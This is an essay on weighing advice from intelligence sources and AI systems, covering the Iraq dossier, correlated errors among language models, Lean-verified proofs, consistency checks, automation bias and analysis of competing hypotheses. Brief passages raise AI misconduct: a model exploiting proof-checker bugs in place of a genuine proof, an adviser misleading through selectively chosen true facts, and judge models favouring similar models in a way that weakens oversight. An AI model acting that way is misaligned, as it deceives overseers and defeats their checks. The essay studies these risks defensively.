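Another report, which arrived in September 2002, seemed to supply the missing support. SIS considered the report so sensitive that it let very few people read it. The Butler Review (2004), a British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff had no access to it. Yet, in a passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the review says that the report "played a major role" in confirming earlier reports that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003, and the man who had supposedly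 provided the information denied ever providing it.

The following year, the Butler Review cast doubt on the other supporting reports. It questioned the line of reporting that included the 45-minute claim, and judged a foreign service's reports on biological agents, which came from Curveball, seriously flawed. In October 2004, a minister announced that SIS had withdrawn both (Hansard, 2004). The sources were all supplying services that were eager for news of Iraqi weapons, and that eagerness may have been enough to lead them all into error, even if none copied another.

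The claim also reached the public without its context. PBS (2004) reported that the review called it unclear and said it should not have appeared in the dossier in that form. According to NNBW's *Inquiry says British Iraq intelligence "seriously flawed"*, the dossier did not explain that the 45 minutes referred to battlefield munitions, not missiles. A shell that troops can fire quickly at an invading army is a very different threat from a missile that can reach another country.

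### Asking one AI model again

The easiest way to get a second opinion from an AI system is to repeat the question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed results from 53 people who had asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult questions 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 40 times out of 50 in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. A smaller version was less consistent, but when it gave the same answer at least 40 times, that answer was wrong only 36% of the time.

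A user can still learn something by asking a model the same question repeatedly. For every model and set of questions that Ding examined, more consistent answers were more often right, though the link was weak. Newer models will have different error rates, but fifty answers from one model still come from the same training. They are like fifty interviews with one witness, which can expose a man who is making up his story as he goes along but not one who is sincerely mistaken.

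### Asking a different model

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when their makers and designs differed.

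One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A user who consulted both would probably have been counting one source twice, with no way of knowing it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

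More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on judging which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93% of the time. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the judges err independently and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

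A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.4. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Verdicts per question | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
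| Five small open models, each asked in two ways | 10 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Those six and the five small models | 11 | 3.8 | 92% |

Adding weak models to strong ones doubled the independent evidence, because the two groups tended to fail on different questions. However, three strong models still gave the most accurate verdicts, since independent judges add little if they are often wrong.

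The effect on a single claim can be large. Suppose an AI model accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and people gave a claim a 10% chance before they asked. If the model accepts it, the probability rises to 50%. If an equally good and fully independent model also accepts it, the probability reaches 90%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the answer is

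p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both accept 6% of false claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. If their errors on true claims are equally correlated, and a claim is 50% likely to be true after the first model accepts it, the second model's agreement raises that probability to only 61%.

Choosing a second model from a different family does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with simple detectors that read a model's internal activity to see whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of detector, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. *Inferred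 Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges who erred independently would have been right 99.99% of the time. The nine models were worth about two independent votes. Human annotators were worth four to six by the same measure, so people share errors too, but less.

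A majority vote can also override a correct answer. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily look like a consensus.

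Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that every model got wrong. The correlations between pairs of models implied that all of them would fail on only about 2%. Like decoys that fool every observer, these shared failures limit how much adding more models can help.

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong, and the better the models are, the more of their apparent mistakes will be of this kind. When 67 models all miss the official answer to a mathematics problem, researchers should check that answer. Kohli judged models against the majority view of 100 people, who may have read some sentences differently from the models. The true correlations are therefore probably somewhat lower than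 the measured ones. But on questions beyond human knowledge, nobody can tell which of the models' shared departures from human opinion are mistakes, so this is little help to someone who needs advice on those questions.

### Looking outside AI

A source with different weaknesses can add more than a better source with the same ones. The second AI model in the example above multiplied the odds by about 1.6. A human source with a likelihood ratio of four is a much poorer judge than either model, but if he were independent of the first model, he would multiply the odds by four, raising the probability from 50% to 80%. Radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted calls can also add more than a second model, because their errors probably have little to do with how developers train language models.

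Evidence that agrees with an AI's forecast adds support only if the AI has not already used it. Suppose the minister's AI adviser predicts that the rival will back down in the strait, and her staff then find an intercepted call in which an admiral complains that his ships are short of fuel. If the AI had read a transcript of the call, its forecast may be based on little more than the admiral's complaint. If it had not, the call is new evidence, though more about whether the rival can fight for long than about whether he will choose to. Her staff could withhold a few reports from the AI to compare with its forecast, but the forecast would then be less informed.

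Human experts can lose their independence in the same way. If three regional specialists each consult the same AI system before they write to the minister, their agreement is circular reporting, even if none of them has spoken to the others. The minister can still get independent views if the specialists write down their own before consulting the system. But if the system is much better than they are, their agreement with it will add little evidence that it is right, and their disagreement will be weak evidence that it is wrong.

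## Checking the claim without trusting the source

The minister's staff can judge an adviser by its record, its training and whether other sources agree with it. They can also test some claims directly, without relying on the adviser.

### Harder to find than to check

Someone who wants two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,633 could try dividing by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-fourth. If a stranger says the numbers are 89 and 97, one multiplication shows that the answer is right, even if the stranger is a liar who stole it.

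Claims like this are the best case for superhuman advice, because checking the answer takes much less skill than finding it. Often, though, this is true only of claims that something exists. If the stranger says that no two such numbers exist for 8,641, a person working by hand has to try all 24 primes to be sure. Similarly, weapons inspectors can prove with a single photograph that a country has a missile, but to prove that it has none they would have to look everywhere.

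### What a check can show

Suppose the missile technician brings drawings of a new guidance unit and says his factory makes 40 a month. His claim can pass four different kinds of check:

| The check shows | For example | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | The parts in the drawings fit together | Whether the unit would work |
| Technical feasibility | Engineers build one, and it works | Whether the factory makes it |
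| Truth | Wreckage from a test flight contains the unit | Whether it matters to the minister |
| Relevance | The unit would let the missile evade the interceptors she is about to buy | What else she should consider |

When a claim passes one kind of check, people easily assume it has passed another. The contractors' drawings of Curveball's trucks, for instance, addressed only whether such trucks were feasible, but the CIA listed the drawings among its reasons to believe him.

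### Penkovsky's manuals and the U-2 photographs

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, photographed thousands of pages of secret documents for the CIA and MI6 in 1961 and 1962. The documents included technical material on the R-12, a medium-range missile that NATO called the SS-4. He did not report that the Soviet Union was sending R-12s to Cuba.

People in Cuba had reported the missiles, among a great many false alarms. Some had seen very long trailers heading for the area around San Cristóbal, in the west of the island. Nobody had to decide how far to trust these witnesses, because a plane could photograph the area. An American U-2 spy plane did so on 14 October 1962, and the next day analysts in Washington found missiles in the pictures.

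When President Kennedy asked on 16 October how his briefers knew what kind of missile was in the photographs, they said they had measured its length. The White House recording of the meeting shows that the measurement left some doubt. The objects were about 67 feet long, close to the length of a 68-foot Soviet missile that could fly about 630 nautical miles. But if their nose cones were not attached, they could have been a 73-foot missile that could fly about 1,100 nautical miles, far enough to reach Washington.

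Penkovsky's documents described the missile's equipment and how its crews operated it, so analysts could compare these descriptions with the photographs and estimate when each site would be ready to fire. *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1992), edited by Mary McAuliffe, includes evaluations from that week marked IRONBARK, the code word for his material.

Some people doubted Penkovsky, including Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, who argued in *Spycatcher* (1987) that Moscow had planted him. But analysts could compare Penkovsky's documents with the equipment the Soviet army was setting up in Cuba. To pass that check, a forgery would have had to describe the real equipment correctly, which would have made it just as useful to the analysts.

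The photographs showed that missiles were in Cuba, and the documents helped to establish what the missiles could do. Kennedy could not learn from either whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would remove the missiles under pressure. The nuclear warheads were also on the island, but the Americans did not find them.

### A proof that a computer can check

Readers can now check a mathematical proof without trusting its author. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a statement and its proof in code. A small program called the kernel then tests whether every step follows from the rules, which are the same whoever wrote the proof.

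On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines long, more than anyone could read. The same day Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reporting that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

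A day after the release, Lean's users certified the result on the Lean community blog, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had reproduced this.
3. The theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
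4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

Lean can check a proof, but a person must judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, and this is where a false claim could most easily get through. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An error of this kind can also make a hard theorem trivial to prove.

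The Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from being misstated, because Lean's shared library already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted and the AI could not adjust to suit its proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement more than a year before anyone had a proof. The statements of other theorems are harder to check. To be sure that a recent AI-generated proof classifies all finite simple groups, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

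The checkers can also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to worry an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone had asked it to. In response, he created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction.

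Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). So an AI also wrote one of the programs that checked an AI-written proof. Users don't have to trust Claude's word, because Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's proof and other people had written other checkers. Any remaining bug would most likely be in the software that builds and runs con-leche, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a flaw. This gives users much stronger assurance than the minister gets from asking two language models the same question.

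### When the answer key is wrong

Most technical advice does not come with a formal proof. The next best check is to ask the adviser a question whose answer somebody already knows. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built *TheoPhysEval* from such questions, asking specialists for unpublished physics problems whose solutions were easy to verify but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 calculations right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

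Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, which makes answers hard to mark. The researchers therefore added specific values to each problem so that a correct solution would produce a particular number. A program could then compare each answer with the specialist's.

Several of Astra's apparent errors were mistakes in the specialists' solutions. As an AI improves, a mismatch with the answer key becomes weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. If a model is right 98% of the time and the key 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 12% of questions, and the model will be right in 83% of those disagreements. An examiner who automatically trusted the key would be making the same mistake as Britain's rocket expert.

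Rechecking the mismatches is sensible, but it can only raise the model's score. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, their numbers would have matched and nobody would have looked again. Examiners would also have to recheck some of the matches to find such cases.

A correct number also does not prove that the reasoning behind it was sound, as *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out. This hardly matters to someone who needs only the number, but it matters a great deal to someone who plans to use the same method on a new problem.

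Errors also become harder to see as models improve. Some of the weaker models in *TheoPhysEval* used five-dimensional formulas on a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would notice at once. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made subtler mistakes. In one, it took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data the question specified. A reader who checked the source would have found a real paper on the right subject and could have missed the error.

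### True, but how much does it matter?

A decision-maker may still not know what to do about a proved result. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-generated findings about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record, a security news site, reported that a computer had checked the proofs in Lean. The main finding was a new quantum attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards. A bank or ministry that had just adopted these standards needed to know whether to replace them.

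Anthropic had shared the findings two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the current standards, the new attack is far slower than known attacks, which are already too slow to be practical. The new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the weakest version of either standard.

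The theorem describes how the cost of an attack grows as the codes get larger. In simplified form, the number of steps is

n^(c × log₂ n),

where n measures the size of each building block of the code and c is a constant that the general result leaves open. Both standards use n = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8. If c were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ or 2⁶⁴ steps, an amount of work that ordinary computers can manage. If c were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴. The same formula covers both cases, so somebody has to work out the actual cost. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding more blocks while n stays the same, so they do not grow in the way that would give the new attack its greatest advantage.

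The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the codes they replace. It also expected the attack to improve soon, and advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine codes of different types and make each one easy to replace. These recommendations are judgments that no proof checker can confirm. The panel also used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost, so its assessment was not fully independent of AI.

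Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Outsiders can easily check a successful attack, but when a company reports finding nothing, they cannot tell how hard it looked. The panel asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. These details would let outsiders judge how much a failed search means.

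### Advice with no answer key

The minister's question about the strait has no formal statement and no answer key. AI systems may also be worse at questions like hers. Kapoor and colleagues described a growing chasm between verifiable and open-ended tasks, drawing on an experiment by their own research project. In that experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

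Two papers are a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR published the results as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

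In both cases people judged the AI's work, which makes sense only while they can recognise good work at least as well as the AI can. If a future system designs an evaluation whose merits METR's staff can't recognise, they may give it the same low mark. *TheoPhysEval* says that agents lack "taste" in problems, but presents this as an impression that can't be quantified.

An open-ended answer usually contains claims that people can check. Suppose the minister's AI adviser says the rival will back down because its navy is short of fuel, its president is negotiating a large loan, and it gave way in a similar dispute six years ago. Her staff can check all three claims, and if they find that the fuel tanks are full, they have less reason to believe the forecast. Even if all three are true, the forecast may be wrong, since a government can be short of fuel and fight anyway. An adviser who wanted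 to mislead her could also choose true facts that point one way and leave out the rest. So her staff should also ask for the best evidence that the rival will fight, and check that too.

### Forecasts that cannot all be right

People can also check an adviser's answers against each other. Suppose the minister's system puts the chance of a naval clash this month at 30%. In separate sessions, her staff get estimates of 20% if she sends the ships and 10% if she keeps them in port. She will do one or the other, so the overall chance must lie between 10% and 20%. Her staff can tell that at least one of the three figures is wrong without knowing anything about the rival.

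In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A chess engine gave opposing valuations to positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record. People could find the chess engine's mistakes even though such engines play far better than any person. These models are now old, but the method does not depend on them.

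Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues took the idea further in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) by measuring an inconsistency as the profit a gambler could make from it. If a system gives a 60% chance that the rival will back down and a 60% chance that it will not, a gambler could sell the system two bets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the rival backs down and the other paying $1 if it does not. He would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever happened. When the researchers compared forecasting systems, those with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This is useful because staff can check consistency immediately, without waiting the months it may take to build a forecasting record.

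A logical contradiction is stronger evidence than the discrepancies the CIA collected against Nosenko. Translation errors or an embarrassing past could explain discrepancies like those, but 30% cannot fall between 10% and 20% under any explanation. The contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one, and it is not evidence of dishonesty.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong. If the system changes its first figure from 30% to 15%, the three forecasts become consistent, since all three could be right if the minister were equally likely to send the ships or not. But the true chances might still be 60% with the ships and 5% without. A system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite will pass many such tests, though its answers contain no information. A system that reasons carefully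 from a false belief, such as that the rival fears war more than it does, will also pass many of them. And if developers train systems to be consistent, the link that Paleka and colleagues found between consistency and accuracy may weaken.

### Do people actually check?

A check protects people only if they carry it out. They may skip it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, even when contrary evidence is at hand.

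In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%, but it fell even though they had the scan in front of them and the training to read it.

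Teaching professionals about AI does not reliably keep them from being misled by it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of AI training (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Half could consult sound advice from a language model. The other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of six cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment.

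A little knowledge may even do harm. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

The people in these studies were members of the public and doctors, not intelligence analysts. The evidence on intelligence officials is mostly what they say about themselves. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, interviewed people in British intelligence and government and ran a simulated crisis with senior officials. The officials were readier to trust intelligence derived from AI when other kinds of source supported it, and trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes.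 These are sound instincts, but officials may not always follow them in practice. The radiologists, too, would probably have said that they always look at the scan. George Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, worries most about outputs that fit what analysts already expect, because they attract less scrutiny. He presents no data, but Curveball's reports also received less scrutiny because they fit what analysts expected.

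As an AI system becomes more accurate, the same amount of checking finds fewer errors. If 2% of its answers are wrong and each takes ten minutes to check, a careful person will need more than eight hours, on average, to find one error. At an error rate of 0.2%, it will take more than 80 hours. Most people will stop checking long before that, and their managers may agree with the decision. Staff who cannot check everything should check the answers that would do the most damage if wrong.

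An organisation can also measure how well its people check. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and counting how many the screeners catch. The minister's office could mix 20 answers it knows to be false with the AI's real ones. If her staff catch only six, their approval of an answer would lower the chance that it is wrong only slightly, for example from 2% to about 1.4%, even if they never rejected a correct answer. But somebody in the office has to invent the planted errors, so they are probably easier to spot than the mistakes of a system that knows more than everyone there.

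## Analysis of competing hypotheses and other structured techniques

An analyst who has checked each claim separately may still have facts that support different explanations, and she has to decide which explanation they favour overall. Structured analytic techniques are meant to guide that decision through written steps. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, which Richards Heuer devised at the CIA.

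### Why agencies adopted structured techniques

After Douglas MacEachin took charge of the CIA's analysts in 1993, he spent weekends reading their published papers. He found that about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third had a flawed one. Jack Davis, a CIA veteran, tells the story in his introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

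MacEachin had analysts trained to spell out their assumptions, but techniques such as ACH stayed largely optional until the failures over 11 September and Iraq. The 2004 American law that called for analytic standards also required structured techniques, and most training courses now teach them. But when a researcher surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, one in three said they never used them.

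A 2009 US government handbook groups the techniques by purpose. Diagnostic techniques, including ACH, make evidence and assumptions explicit. Contrarian techniques, such as devil's advocacy, challenge a settled view, and imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming, widen the range of possibilities analysts consider.

The simplest diagnostic technique is the key assumptions check. Analysts list what must be true for their judgment to hold, then ask why they believe each item and what would make it false. Had Israeli analysts used it in 1973, they would have had to write down their assumption that Egypt meant to advance deep into Sinai, which proved false. The check works only if someone taking part recognises that the group is making the assumption.

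### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the answer that seems likeliest and then look for evidence to support it. They tend to find plenty, but miss that most of it would fit other answers too. ACH has them compare all the answers at once:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that should have happened but did not.
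3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword or add hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Work down each column, trying to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Ask which few items decide the result, and what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
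7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that lost.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

At the first step of ACH, Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis merely because no evidence supports it. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer points out that if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see none. He believes ACH would have kept the possibility of hidden preparations on the list, though he was writing after the tests.

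### A worked matrix

Suppose an analyst wants to judge the technician who says that his country's new missile has failed three tests. She considers three hypotheses: he is honest and right, he is honest but mistaken, or he is passing on a story he knows to be false. She gives 0 to evidence that fits a hypothesis or has no bearing on it, −1 to evidence that conflicts with it and −2 to evidence that conflicts strongly.

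| Evidence | Truthful | Mistaken | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| He describes the failures in accurate technical detail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of his earlier reports cost his country a valuable agent | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Radar tracked a full-length flight on one of the three dates | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two engineers who do not know him mention the failures in intercepted calls | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| He cannot name anyone who ran the tests | −1 | 0 | −1 |
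| **Total** | **−3** | **−2** | **−4** |

The last two rows need explanation. If the technician is mistaken, two strangers must have made the same mistake, which is unlikely. If he is lying, his country's security service may have staged the calls, so the calls are weaker evidence against lying. A man who had watched the tests would know who ran them, and a service preparing a liar would probably have told him, but someone repeating factory gossip might well not know.

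"Mistaken" has the least against it, so ACH favours it by a narrow margin.

The technical detail in the first row does not help us choose among the three hypotheses. If each kind of source would supply such detail 90% of the time, hearing it makes no hypothesis more or less likely, and deleting the row changes no total. Yet such detail was one of the main reasons analysts believed Curveball.

Without the radar track, the totals become −1, −2 and −4, and "truthful" ranks first. The analyst therefore knows to check next whether the radar tracked the new missile or an older type. Removing evidence in this way is the sixth step, and it may be the most useful part of the method.

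### Where ACH departs from Bayes' rule

Adding up the marks is a rough way of applying Bayes' rule. Suppose −1 means an item is half as likely under a hypothesis as it would be if it fitted, and −2 means a quarter as likely. The totals of −3, −2 and −4 then correspond to relative likelihoods of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/16. If the three hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, their probabilities are now 29%, 57% and 14%, which gives the same ranking as ACH.

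The hypotheses are seldom equally probable beforehand. If 70% of similar reports prove truthful, 25% mistaken and 5% deceptive, the same evidence gives probabilities of 57%, 41% and 2%, and "truthful" becomes the most probable hypothesis. The standard matrix leaves out these starting probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that ACH and Bayes' rule can therefore disagree when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others.

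ACH also counts only the evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose four items strongly support one hypothesis and a fifth strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. A rival with almost no support and one mild contradiction scores −1 and wins. Heuer's reason is that analysts can find a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, while a single contradiction may be enough to reject one. One black swan does disprove the claim that "all swans are white", but one radar track cannot disprove the technician's story in the same way.

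Evidence that is consistent with two hypotheses can still favour one of them. If a truthful source would give accurate detail 90% of the time and a mistaken one only 30%, accurate detail favours "truthful" by three to one, although the analyst might reasonably mark both cells 0. Heuer suggests, as an optional refinement, writing in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule uses these probabilities, so recording them would answer much of this objection.

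A practical weakness is that analysts who agree about the evidence can get different results because they differ over when a conflict deserves −2 rather than −1. Suppose five items conflict mildly with hypothesis A, and three conflict somewhat more with B. An analyst who gives −2 readily will score A at −5 and B at −6, and prefer A. One who rarely gives −2 will score B at −3 instead, and prefer B.

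The result can also depend on how the analyst divides up the evidence. If she gave each intercepted call its own row, "mistaken" would fall to −4 and "truthful" would rank first. Separate rows make sense if the engineers learned of the failures independently, but not if one told the other. ACH has no rule for this. In one experiment, people using it tended to rate two items that always occurred together as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

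### What happened when researchers tested it

Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work however they liked. The analysts, who had about 14 months' experience on average, had to judge which of four tribes an imaginary detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language. Bayes' rule gave the correct probabilities, assuming the characteristics were unrelated within each tribe.

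A companion analysis of the same trial compared the analysts' answers with these probabilities:

| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 1 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation with the true usefulness of each clue | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The difference in average error could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not show that ACH does harm. But any benefit is probably small, since the plausible range for the effect ran from 0.02 better to 0.11 worse. ACH clearly helped analysts recognise which clues were useful, but those who recognised them best were hardly more accurate in their final answers.

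Both groups did badly. Someone who ignored every clue and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an average error of about 0.10, less than half that of either group. The analysts using ACH were less likely than the others to use those shares.

The trained analysts in the trial did not fully follow ACH as Heuer wrote it. They skipped steps, and most also counted supporting evidence. In the other group, 80% drew a similar matrix without being asked, so the trial mostly compared Heuer's procedure with that group's own way of using a matrix.

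Defenders of ACH could object that real evidence does not come as exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed this by using vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and claims from two informants graded under the Admiralty Code. Participants first gave a probability for each phrase and grade, so the researchers could test whether their later judgments were consistent with these figures.

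ACH gave no advantage on any measure. The cases had no correct answers, so all the measures tested consistency. In both groups, the probabilities people gave for "gang member" and "street artist" added up to more than 100%, and people changed their minds less than they should have, given their own figures. The six cases formed three pairs with the evidence reversed. Answers within a pair differed by 0.22 on average with ACH and 0.18 without it, so ACH was, if anything, slightly less consistent.

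ACH is supposed to expose worthless evidence, so the most worrying result is that participants using it still gave such evidence weight. When they judged a claim to be no better than a coin toss, they gave it about 30% of the weight they gave a claim they considered certain. At that rate, three informants of unknown reliability could cancel out one completely reliable informant. People who did not use ACH may have made the same mistake, but the researchers did not measure it in that group.

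In a trial with 191 law students, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*) taught half of them ACH and gave the other half general information about biases. The students read about a suspect and chose six questions from a list of 24, half of which could incriminate him and half of which could clear him. Both groups preferred the questions that could clear him, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

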